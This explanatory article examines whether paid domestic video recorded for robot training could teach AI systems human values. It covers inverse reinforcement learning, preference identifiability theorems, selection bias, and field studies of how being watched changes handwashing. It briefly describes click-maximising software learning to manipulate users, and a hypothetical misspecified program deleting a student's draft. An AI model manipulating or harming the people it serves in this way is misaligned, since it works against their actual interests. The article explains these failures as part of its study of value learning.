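# What recorded everyday behaviour can and cannot teach AI systems about human values

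## Home video as evidence of what people value

Value learning is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people actually want. In value learning, a system has to work out what people care about from evidence instead of being given a fixed goal. This evidence might be text, answers to questions, ratings or behaviour. Since the late 1990s, some researchers have argued that behaviour is the most basic of these.

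For most of that time there was little recorded home life to learn from. That changed quickly when robotics companies began paying for domestic video, meaning recordings of people's ordinary activity at home from fixed or worn cameras. Most of what they buy is egocentric video, which comes from a camera on the head or body and shows roughly what the wearer sees. The companies want it to teach robots to cook and clean. Whether a machine could also use it to learn what the people on film value depends a good deal on how the footage is produced.

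### What companies record, and what they pay

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, runs a phone app called Index that pays people to film themselves doing tasks. The company made the app public in August 2026, after running it unannounced for four months. Figure's *Introducing Index* reported 16 million uploaded videos, 44,000 weekly users and downloads in 108 countries. Contributors had earned $15 million, a little under a dollar per video. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reported that by October the founder, Brett Adcock, was giving figures of 37.5 million videos and 1.26 million downloads.

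These are the company's own numbers, and they count uploads before any filtering. In August the company was receiving about 1,800 hours of video every hour. Ego4D, a large academic collection of first-person video of daily life from 2022, holds 3,670 hours in total.

Figure's competitors include Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, and the Chinese retailer JD.com. Memories.ai says that its contributors recorded more than a million hours in a single month and that it wants ten million by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). JD.com plans to pass ten million hours within two years. Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence* puts the workforce for this at over 100,000 employees and 500,000 people from outside the company, with homes among the settings. Demand has grown fast, according to Yao Maoqing, who runs the Chinese data supplier Mifeng. He says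 that buyers mostly talked of 10,000 hours in early 2025 and soon talked of a million in 2026, and that some now ask for ten million (张, 2026, *机器人开始向更多人类买数据*).

Pay for recording everyday tasks varies with place. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai who straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes for 250 rupees an hour, just over two dollars. Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in China, does chores on camera six hours a day for 20 yuan ($3) an hour, according to Rest of World. Mindrift's *Get paid to record what you do every day*, an advert for residents of Latin America, offers $6. In the United States, an advert on Handshake offers $7.25 for the first hour of each day, rising to $9 from the third. Claru's *Household Chores Video Capture* (2026) offers $15 and asks for "real, lived-in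 scenes". Human footage sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour in China, according to 易.

Some of these videos don't show home life, even where the setting looks like a home. Objectways, the firm that buys Sriramyachandra's videos, also has a studio where workers film chores in fake furnished rooms. It changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours to give clients some variety. One worker, a 21-year-old engineering graduate, records around 90 short videos a day, folding towels on nearly every spot on the bed, and these shouldn't be taken as evidence of her own preferences. Index users can book a contributor to do chores in their home, but the resulting video reflects the visitor's idea of a tidy room or the customer's instructions. Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big* came closer to unprompted life. The company says it collected video passively while people went about in real homes belonging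 to the property company Brookfield. Figure used the video to teach a robot to find its way to places like the fridge.

Researchers also have large video collections, but homes make up only a small part of some of them. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset in which households supply 17% of the hours. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) reports on models trained on footage from 116 kinds of place, and no kind, homes included, makes up more than 8.3% of it. The largest collection, described in *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026), contains a million hours gathered mostly from the web.

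| Dataset | Hours | People recording | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | 37 | Participants' own kitchens |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 | Daily life in 9 countries |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 | Mostly workplaces, including trades practised at home; 17% households |
| Training set of Dong and colleagues | 30,000 | 14,019 | 116 kinds of place |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Not reported | Manual labour |
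| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | – | Mixed, largely web video |

The household share may well fall further. Yao says the market already has far too much footage of people folding clothes, and that clients now want videos of plumbing, car repair and hairdressing.

The buyers are paying for recordings of movement. Shao gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee, for which the useful part of a recording is how someone grips the cup, positions it beneath the grinder and moves it without spilling. Sriramyachandra's app blares "hands not detected" when she films badly, but the arrangement doesn't depend on why she is slicing mangoes or for whom. The method has had doubters even as a way to teach movement, and the roboticist Alan Fern told Rest of World that it was "very unproven". However, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reported that in a September 2026 test in unfamiliar homes, training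 on Index video raised the success rate of Figure's robots from 9% to 56%. None of these companies gives learning values as one of its purposes.

### Why look for values in behaviour

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known argument for using recorded behaviour as evidence of what people value in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and restated it in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

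Engineers normally write down an objective and build a machine that pursues it. Russell thinks this will stop working as machines become more capable, because people can seldom write down everything they want. A machine with an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever its designer left out, and a sufficiently capable one will act to prevent interference. Russell's present-day example is social media software that maximises clicks. In his account, the software can get more clicks by learning what people like, but it also learns to manipulate them into clicking more predictably.

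In Russell's alternative, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can, and it starts out uncertain what those preferences are. The remaining principle, the one that matters for video, is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." Because the machine may be wrong about what people want, it has a reason to keep looking for evidence. It also has a reason to let people switch it off, since someone reaching for the switch is fairly good evidence that it has got something wrong.

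Answering a question and writing a letter of complaint are both behaviour, so the principle does not obviously favour silent watching over asking. Chore videos show only a narrow range of what people do, and the Handshake advert lists "No speaking" among the attractions of the job.

The proposal's technical method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns behaviour that earns more of them. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it, given an assumption about how people turn goals into actions.

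Suppose a camera records a woman cooking a stew. Before adding the chilli, she spoons a portion into a second pan. A robot that copies her movements learns to do the same. A program that uses inverse reinforcement learning looks for goals that would explain why she did it. Wanting a quick dinner explains it poorly, because the second pan means more washing-up. But if she wanted everyone at the table to be able to eat, and her son can't stand spicy food, the second pan makes sense. A robot that had learned this goal would use only one pan on a night when the son was away, whereas the copying robot would still use two.

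The program might have inferred the wrong goal. The mild portion could have been for a neighbour or for tomorrow's lunch. One evening's video fits all of these explanations, and a hundred evenings would narrow them down only if the program has a decent idea of how reliably people act on their goals.

Russell also distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning from what he calls an assistance game. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observed person acts as she would have acted anyway. In an assistance game, the robot's presence affects what she does, and she may try to teach it, perhaps by pointing at the small pan and then at her son. The paid mango videos from Chennai fit neither description very well. Sriramyachandra knows about the camera, so the footage does not show undisturbed behaviour, and she is supplying what the client ordered rather than trying to tell a robot what she cares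 about.

### Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences

*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a forum summary of Russell's book, points out that he uses "preferences" roughly as an economist would. In everyday speech, "what he wants" can mean several different things.

A father spends most evenings on the sofa, scrolling through his phone, while his daughter falls asleep to an audiobook. When asked, he says he would like to be reading to her. His revealed preference, the one an observer infers from what he does, is for the phone, while the preference he reports, his stated preference, is for reading. If he still wants to read to her after considering how tired he is at eight o'clock, what he gets out of the phone, and how few years remain in which she will want a story, then reading is also his endorsed preference, the one he stands by after informed reflection.

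In this case his answer was a better guide to what he endorses than his behaviour was, but the reverse could also have been true. Suppose he said "reading" because he thinks fathers ought to say so, and on reflection he decides he wants to keep the hour on the phone, much of which he spends messaging a brother abroad. An observer would then have learned more about what he endorses by watching him than by asking him.

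Even the revealed preference is an inference, because the camera doesn't record preferences directly. The video shows a man with a phone. He may prefer the phone to his daughter's company, or he may be too tired for anything that takes effort, in which case his behaviour has very little to do with the phone.

A household robot would have to choose which preference to serve. It would bring him the charger if it followed his revealed preference, but if it followed his endorsed one, it might leave the book on the arm of the sofa, which he could find helpful or very irritating.

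### From values to training data

Error can enter at several steps between what this father values and what a model could learn about him. People don't always act on their values, and they may act differently when someone is watching. Only some agree to be watched. A company then keeps part of the footage, and a model draws inferences from that part.

If a man wants to read in the evenings but scrolls on his phone instead, even a perfect record of his behaviour would mislead a model that took it at face value. If he wears a head-mounted camera and knows that a stranger may see the video, he may well pick up the book. This kind of change is called reactivity. For most research purposes it contaminates the data, because the recording no longer shows what he normally does. Its effect on value learning is harder to judge. The filmed evening would be a worse record of his habits, but it might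 be a better record of what he endorses. It might instead show what he thinks a stranger would approve of, and the video would look the same in either case.

Some people may refuse to wear the camera. A few dollars an hour will tempt some households much more than others, and one parent may not want a robotics company to have video of their child. If the families who sign up live differently from those who refuse, the footage has selection bias, and a model trained on it learns about the families who signed up rather than families in general.

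If he does agree, the footage of his evening is unlikely to survive curation, the filtering and cutting that comes before training. The scrolling would probably be cut because it is not a chore. The bedtime story would probably be cut too under the rules of Amirian and colleagues, who keep only segments in which the wearer's hands perform the named task and remove every frame flagged as showing a child. Footage of the father folding his daughter's pyjamas might be kept, and a model could conclude from it that he values tidiness.

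More footage does not fix this. Extra hours average out chance events, such as a week when he had the flu, but they don't restore bedtime stories that are missing from every family's footage for the same reason. Ten million hours would only make a model more confident in a picture of family life without them. The errors also run in different directions. Being filmed made this father more likely to pick up the book, and editing then removed it from the footage, so no single adjustment would correct the data.

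Psychologists have measured how observation changes behaviour, survey researchers have studied who consents, and economists have compared people's choices with their stated wishes. Computer scientists have worked mostly on the last step, inferring values from recorded behaviour. Their results show the limits of what a machine could learn about values even from complete recordings of people who hadn't noticed the camera.

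## What mathematics says about inferring values from behaviour

Even if every household were filmed without knowing it and nothing were cut, a program's inferences about people's goals would depend on an assumption that the recordings can't supply. The program would have to assume something about how people get from wanting something to doing it.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), using a Markov decision process, a standard model of someone making decisions in sequence. The model has states (the child is in bed, the dishes are in the sink), actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. It also has a reward function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is for the person, and a discount rate γ between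 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for what the person does in each state. The program receives the policy and every part of the model except the reward function, which it has to infer.

Ng and Russell began with a person who acts optimally. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains their theorem for someone who takes the same action, action 1, in every state. (This loses nothing, because one can relabel the actions so that whatever she does counts as action 1.) Her policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

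(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities for actions 1 and a. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she expects from each state if she keeps to her routine. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares the states she reaches by action 1 with those she would reach by action a. So the condition is that no departure from her routine would increase that expected total.

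Many lists of rewards meet this condition. A list of zeros always does, since someone who values nothing has no reason to act differently. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested some rules for choosing among the candidates. One was to prefer rewards that make the observed action beat the next best by a wide margin. Another was to prefer small rewards, with most states worth nothing. These rules are sensible for an engineering task that needs a usable answer. But a mother's values needn't be the ones that make her routine look most clearly best, and she may well care a little about many things.

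Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to all of them leaves a person's ranking of options unchanged. More evidence can remove some of the rest. The woman who cooked a mild portion of stew in a second pan might have been cooking for her son or for a neighbour, and an evening when the son is away would help to tell which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a further ambiguity that arises because people make mistakes and that can remain however many evenings are recorded.

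### Reliability and strength of preference

The usual way to allow for mistakes is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(b × value), where b measures how reliably the person chooses. For two options this becomes

P = 1/(1 + exp(−bD)),

where D is the value of the first option minus the value of the second, and P is the probability of choosing the first. If b is zero the person is tossing a coin. If b is very large she almost always picks the better option.

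Mistakes turn out to be useful. A person who always chooses the better option reveals which one it is, but nothing about how much better. Under the Boltzmann model her slips carry that information, because people slip less often when more is at stake. Turning the formula round gives

bD = ln(P/(1 − P)).

Suppose a parent reads to her child on 70 evenings out of 100 and scrolls on her phone on the other 30. The right-hand side is ln(70/30), so bD is about 0.85, but many pairs of b and D give that product. She may be a careful person with a weak preference for reading (b = 4, D = 0.21), or a careless one with a strong preference (b = 0.25, D = 3.39). She may even prefer her phone and tend to do what she likes less (b = −1, D = −0.85). In each case she would read on about 7,000 evenings out of 10,000, so a longer recording doesn't help. Only the product bD is identifiable, meaning that unlimited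 data would single out one value for it.

How much this matters depends on what the machine has to do. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program using the Boltzmann model with the wrong b still ranks all of a person's possible policies correctly, provided the true b is positive and the same in every situation. A robot that only has to rank one parent's options therefore doesn't need to know whether that parent is the careful one or the careless one.

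It can't ignore the difference if b varies. A parent may choose carefully at breakfast and carelessly at eight in the evening, and then the footage won't show whether she cares more about breakfast or bedtime. The same problem arises between people. A teenager who takes whichever plate is nearest may care as much about dinner as a decisive younger brother does, but a robot that treats their choices as equally reliable will favour the brother's preferences when it cooks.

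Skalse and Abate rule out the perverse parent only by requiring b to be positive. This assumption is surely right about most people most of the time, but they did not derive it from the data.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalised the problem from a single number b to every way a person might get from goals to behaviour. They call this link the person's planner, and it includes her reasoning, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. An explanation of what someone does is then a planner paired with a reward function, and the pair fits if the planner turns those rewards into the recorded behaviour.

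The observing program starts with the best possible data, a complete description of the environment and of what the person would do in every state. More video would not help, because the program can already predict every action.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) produces that behaviour from that reward function. They proved it in one line by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are. A parent who reads every night might love reading, hate it, or care only about stamps, and in each case some planner would have her read every night.

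This limits what a machine can safely do. The usual measure is regret, or how far an outcome falls short of the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the machine follows, its regret would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

An obvious objection is that a planner that ignores all goals is a silly theory of a person. Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they choose among them using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore examined whether this preference would make it possible to infer values from behaviour. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

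It doesn't rescue it. There are at least three silly explanations that always fit:

- The person has no preferences, and her planner simply outputs what she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and in every situation she gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she did and 0 for anything else. If she burned the rice, she wanted burnt rice.
- She gets a reward of −1 for everything she does and 0 for everything else, and her planner always picks the worst option.

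Any explanation, including the true one, produces the behaviour when its planner is run on its rewards, so the shortest description of the behaviour is never much longer than the description of the explanation. Each silly explanation consists of the behaviour plus a few short instructions. All of them are therefore within a few instructions of the simplest possible explanation, and a program that looks for the simplest explanation may well select one of them.

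A second result is that an explanation in which the parent wants the opposite of everything she really wants is about as simple as the true one. This explanation puts a minus sign in front of her real rewards and another inside her planner, so that the planner pursues the reverse of whatever rewards it receives. The two signs cancel, leaving her behaviour the same, and they add almost nothing to the length of a program.

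Armstrong and Mindermann argue for, but do not prove, the conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the silly ones. A true explanation would have to record the size of every bias, and the biases are untidy. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against Occam's razor doesn't depend on it, because the argument from minus signs is sufficient.

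The one technical way around the theorem would be to design a programming language in which the true explanation is a single character, since a program's length depends on the language. The theorem excludes this by requiring a language in which a few basic operations, such as negation, are short to write. The requirement seems fair, since anyone able to design the special language would already know the true explanation.

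*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that discusses the theorem, points out that no data will ever separate two scientific theories with strictly identical predictions, but that this often doesn't matter because either can be used to make predictions. A household robot also has to decide what to do. Two explanations may both predict that this parent will read on 70 evenings in the next 100, while one implies that the robot should put the book within reach and the other that it should hide it.

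People can work out what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not get from observation, for instance about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A machine would need some too, and its designers would have to put them in.

### Adding assumptions about human error

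Rohin Shah and colleagues at Berkeley give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that treats her as nearly rational can't determine whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. The right explanation is almost certainly the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long things take. But a program that assumes the wrong bias could do worse than one that assumes no bias. If it assumed that she overvalues immediate pleasures, it might infer that she enjoys writing through the night and delete the draft so that she can do it again.

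Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a program could learn people's errors from data instead of assuming them. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they still had to assume something. In one version, the program starts with data from tasks where people's goals are given. It learns how people go wrong on those tasks and uses this to infer their goals on others. In the other version, the program is given no goals. It starts by assuming that people are close to optimal and adjusts from there.

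They tested both on simulated people moving around a small grid of good and bad locations. Some of the simulated people gave in to nearby temptations, some were overconfident or underconfident about slipping into danger, and some couldn't see far ahead. Learning the errors gave better inferences than assuming the wrong error. But to learn a planner, they had to replace exact calculation with a neural network that only approximates planning, and this lost far more accuracy than the learning gained, even when the program knew some of the goals. They concluded that programs would need an approach between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

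The approximation may matter less with today's neural networks, which are far more capable than those of 2019. The assumption that people plan the same way on similar tasks is a deeper worry, and Shah and colleagues themselves call it strong. A program could learn a good deal about a father's mistakes by watching him assemble a bookcase, because the goal is obvious. It is less clear that this would help the program interpret what he does on the sofa when he is tired. When the goal is less obvious, somebody has to tell the program what it was, which usually means asking him.

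Another approach is to build particular human failings into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. Their program infers a person's preferences, beliefs and inconsistency over time together, from the same few actions.

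Hyperbolic discounting models inconsistency over time by valuing a reward d days away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so the person takes the $100. If both rewards are delayed by 30 days, the order reverses, because the $100 is now worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44. The person sincerely plans to wait for the larger sum, but takes the smaller one when the day comes.

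In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but knows herself better, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model that allows only for random error has to treat Alice's stop as a preference for doughnuts or as a slip. The new model can explain it as temptation, since she was unlikely to head for the café unless she wanted to go there. Given three trips, two of which ended at the doughnut shop, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. The model also allows for ignorance. Someone who walks past a noodle shop that has closed may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

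Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain similar trips. In one experiment with 120 participants, the most popular explanations were that the person had given in to temptation or was avoiding it, much as the model had inferred. The participants had already seen two trips suggesting a preference for the café, which must have helped them reach these explanations. The agreement is encouraging, but it shows only that the model judges these trips as people do. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, it does so because Evans and colleagues gave it assumptions that people already share, and the experiment can't test whether those assumptions are true.

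*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) makes different assumptions from earlier work. It starts with a list of the values that matter in a situation and treats a person's value system as a set of weights on them. The program learns what each value means in practice and how heavily each person weighs it. The researchers tested it on a simulated firefighting task and on simulated route choices through a road network based on Shanghai's. A fixed list makes the problem much more manageable, but it excludes any value that nobody thought to include. The method also assumes that values are the main thing guiding behaviour, which is more plausible for a simulated firefighter than for a parent who is tired at the end of the day.

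### When the model is slightly wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that findings from psychology can make these models of people more accurate, but that the models will always contain some error. The practical question is whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred values.

Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that the Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of errors if the program only has to find a person's best policy. In every situation, the person must take the best action more often than any other single action, and take every other action at least occasionally. The assumption that people are perfectly optimal tolerates no error, so allowing for mistakes is an improvement. But the condition fails when people usually act against their values, like a smoker who wants to quit but smokes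 most days, or a father who wants to read but scrolls most days instead.

If the program has to rank all of a person's policies correctly, not just find the best one, the Boltzmann model tolerates no mistake except a wrong b. This strict standard counts even a trivial misordering as a failure. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected that a small error in, say, the discount rate would still lead to roughly the right ranking. They tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measuring the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. They found that arbitrarily small errors could lead to large distances.

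One of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. The two-option case shows how these can do damage. With b = 1, a parent who reads on 51 evenings out of 100 has D = 0.04, and one who reads on 49 has D = −0.04, so an error of two evenings can reverse the inferred preference. A parent who really is that close to indifference has little to lose from the reversal, and their measure does ignore how strong preferences are. But 51 evenings could also come from a careless parent with a strong preference, who has a lot to lose.

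More surprisingly, a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead a program to infer a reward function that favours very different behaviour. Suppose the program assumes that people value a reward one moment away at 0.99 times its immediate value. It then can't rule out a reward function that gives 990 for opening a book and subtracts 1,000 for closing it a moment later. For a person with that discount factor, the later loss counts as 990 when the book is opened, so the two cancel and behaviour doesn't change. If the true factor is 0.98, the loss counts as 980 and each opening is worth a net 10, which may be more than anything else that happens that evening. Making the error smaller doesn't remove the problem, because a larger pair of rewards and losses restores it. Skalse and Abate prove the same about small errors in the program's model of how actions lead to outcomes, such as how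 likely a child is to fall asleep during a story.

These are worst cases. A program with Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards would be unlikely to infer a reward of 990 for opening a book, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results. The restriction only helps if the true rewards are among those still allowed. The theorems show that a mostly accurate model of human behaviour doesn't guarantee that the inferred values will be mostly accurate, but they don't show that inverse reinforcement learning usually fails.

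### People who are still learning

All of these results assume that the person's behaviour is settled. A couple with a new baby may try three bedtime routines in a month, and what they do in the first week is a poor guide to what they will end up preferring. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, using the example of a film recommendation system whose user tries several genres before finding that thrillers suit them best.

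The first result requires only that the person gets better with practice, so that their average shortfall per choice, compared with always doing the best thing, shrinks towards zero. A program can then find the best action simply by guessing that whatever the person did last is what they like most. Its total error exceeds the person's by at most a small constant. But in general the program cannot learn more than this, because someone who has perfected a routine no longer gives evidence about the alternatives. If a user ends up watching only thrillers, the viewing record is the same whether they find comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

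The second assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann model and that their estimate of their own rewards converges on the truth. Because such a person still tries the worse options now and then, the program can count how often they choose each option and convert the counts into values with the logarithm in the formula for bD. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the person learns fast enough, the average error shrinks towards zero, so the early weeks, when the person is still confused, eventually stop mattering. The conversion only works if the program knows b and the person tries every option at least once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that the Boltzmann model does not capture the limits on human reasoning, and they leave some cases as conjectures.

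### Inferring values from other values

Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, is more optimistic, but *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a "value generalization problem". Even a program that inferred values perfectly from behaviour would learn only about situations that had come up. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, for example, but has never had occasion to show it. Footage from a typical home contains no scorpions, house fires or new technologies.

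The proposed solution is to infer some values from others. People want many things because they expect them to lead to something else they want. Miriam, for example, gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. If flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it. An observer who sees her get vaccinated can also work backwards and infer that she dislikes flu.

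De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have missed this because a standard reward function records how much Miriam values each outcome but not why. A program that observed her at the clinic might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and it would then have no basis to predict that she would wash her hands.

A program that understood why people act as they do could be quite valuable for interpreting domestic video. Footage may show a parent correcting homework and answering a child's questions about whales but contain no bedtime stories, and the program could still guess that the parent would value reading too. People often make such guesses about strangers and are usually right.

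The method needs a correct starting point, though. It assumes that people pursue what they value in a broadly sensible way, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Any error in a parent's basic values will carry over to everything the program derives from them. The method also requires information about what people believe. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for a person who values smoking only because they wrongly think it harmless.

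### A worked example

This example adds some neighbours to the case of the father on the sofa. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity everyone has b = 1, so the program has the right model and the right reliability. The only choice is whether to read to the child.

| | Evenings of reading per 100 | D |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting parents, filmed | 70 | 0.85 |
| Consenting parents, not filmed | 50 | 0 |
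| Parents who refuse filming | 40 | −0.41 |
| All parents, not filmed | 42 | −0.32 |
| What parents would want on reflection | 90 | 2.20 |

Only 20% of households agree to the cameras. The figure for all parents is therefore 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 42.

A company that films these homes sees reading on 70 evenings in 100 and infers that D is 0.85. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.42 to 1.27 with 100 evenings of footage, and 0.80 to 0.89 with 10,000. The narrower interval excludes both what parents ordinarily do and what they would want on reflection. Another million evenings would narrow the interval further, still around 0.85.

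Suppose a good statistician corrects the estimate for the effect of the camera, which lowers it to 0. Correcting for the households that refused lowers it further, to −0.32. This figure accurately summarises how parents behave when nobody is filming, but it is further from 2.20 than the uncorrected estimate was. A robot relying on it would conclude that parents slightly prefer not to read to their children.

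Changing b doesn't solve this. A program that assumed b = 0.39 would get 2.20 from the filmed evenings, but only by luck. For the 42 unfilmed evenings, no positive b gives a positive D.

Adding a term c for whatever gets in the way, such as being tired at eight o'clock, could solve this, but the record of reading alone can't determine both D and c. If the probability of reading is 1/(1 + exp(−(D − c))), parents who strongly want to read (D = 2.20) and face a large obstacle (c = 2.52) will read on 42 evenings, and so will parents who slightly prefer their phones (D = −0.32) and face no obstacle. Any D fits, as long as c is 0.32 larger than D. To choose between these explanations, the company would have to measure tiredness in some other way or ask the parents.

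## Experiments comparing watched and unwatched behaviour

The worked example assumed that a camera would raise reading from 50 evenings in 100 to 70. Measuring such a change in a real home is difficult because the family's unwatched behaviour also has to be recorded. Researchers have partly solved this problem by leaving behind an instrument that people notice less than they would a visitor.

### Soap in Bangladeshi homes

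Ram, Halder and colleagues (2010), in *Is structured observation a valid technique to measure handwashing behavior?*, gave households in rural Bangladesh bars of soap with motion sensors inside. Some days later, an observer sat in each home for five hours. The researchers compared how often the soap moved during the visit with how often it moved in the same five hours on earlier days. In the 45 households with usable data, the median number of movements rose from 3.7 to 5.0, an increase of 35%. Soap use rose by at least a fifth in 62% of households and at least doubled in 22%.

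The earlier days were not completely unwatched, because interviewers had told each mother that the "special" soap collected information about its use (Ram, Luby and colleagues 2010, *Improving Measures of Handwashing Behavior*, the longer account of the study). If this made families wash more from the start, the comparison understates the effect of being studied. The researchers looked for a burst of washing that faded as the novelty wore off. In one group, soap use averaged 9.0 on the first full day and 7.6 on the next two, a drop that could easily be due to chance. In the other group, it did not drop.

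The human observers missed some uses of soap, noting an average of 1.8 per visit while the sensors recorded 6.3. Some of the extra movement may have been laundry, though. A sensor can't tell who used the soap or whether they used it at an important moment, as Ram (2010) acknowledges in a practical guide to these methods.

Ram and colleagues singled out the twelve households, about a quarter of the total, whose soap use rose most. These twelve accounted for almost nine-tenths of the increase, and soap use in the other 33 hardly changed. Selecting households this way exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because soap use varies from day to day and some of the twelve would probably have washed more that day anyway. On ordinary days, the twelve had used soap about as often as the other households.

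The reactive households were more likely to own a mobile phone and to have a latrine they didn't share. In only one of the study's two groups, their mothers had also had more schooling, 8.5 years against 4.6. Reactivity had no clear link to the researchers' overall ranking of household wealth. With only twelve reactive households and a long list of traits to compare, a few differences would turn up by chance. But if the effect really is this uneven, correcting for it by taking 35% off every household's figure would give a roughly accurate average but the wrong figure for most families.

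The visits also did not help to identify which households used more soap, which is more worrying for value learning. Households where the observer saw someone use soap ordinarily used it 1.52 times per person per day, compared with 1.54 in households where the observer saw none. Only nine households were in the second group, so the comparison could have missed a modest relationship. Still, a program that ranked these households by their soap use during the visit would have learned very little about how they ranked the rest of the week.

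Halder, Tronchet and colleagues (2010), in *Observed hand cleanliness and other measures of handwashing behavior in rural Bangladesh*, measured handwashing in three ways. Fieldworkers watched 1,000 households for five hours each. About two months later, they asked caregivers in a larger sample what they had done the last time, and asked many of them to show how they usually washed after defecation. The table gives the share who washed both hands with soap.

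| Occasion | Reported | Demonstrated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After defecation | 47% | 51% | 33% |
| After cleaning a child who had defecated | 43% | – | 22% |
| Before feeding a child | 9% | – | 1% |
| Before eating | 12% | – | 0.5% |

The 33% figure is imprecise because it comes from just 23 washings on about 70 occasions. It was also recorded with observers present. If being watched increased washing as much as it increased soap use in Ram's study, the unwatched rate would be about 24%.

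Of the three measures, the demonstration most resembles a paid chore video, in which someone performs an everyday task on request. The handwashing rate in the demonstrations was close to what people reported and well above what observers saw. But the demonstrations weren't pure performance, since almost half of the caregivers did not wash both hands with soap even when a fieldworker asked them to show how they washed. People can't put on a show of following a rule they don't hold or know about, and many people in Bangladesh believe that water is enough if the hands look clean.

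### Cameras, recorders and meters

Pickering, Blum and colleagues (2014), in *Video Surveillance Captures Student Hand Hygiene Behavior*, tested the effect of a camera itself at four primary schools in Kibera, an informal settlement in Nairobi. Two had soap outside the latrines and two had hand sanitiser. Over eight weeks the researchers filmed the washing stations on some days, sent an observer on others, and sometimes did both. The cameras were inside electrical boxes, but school staff had told the pupils about them. The table shows how often pupils cleaned their hands after using the latrine.

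| | Observer only | Camera only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap schools | 36% | 39% | 45–47% |
| Sanitiser schools | 83% | 81% | 83–84% |

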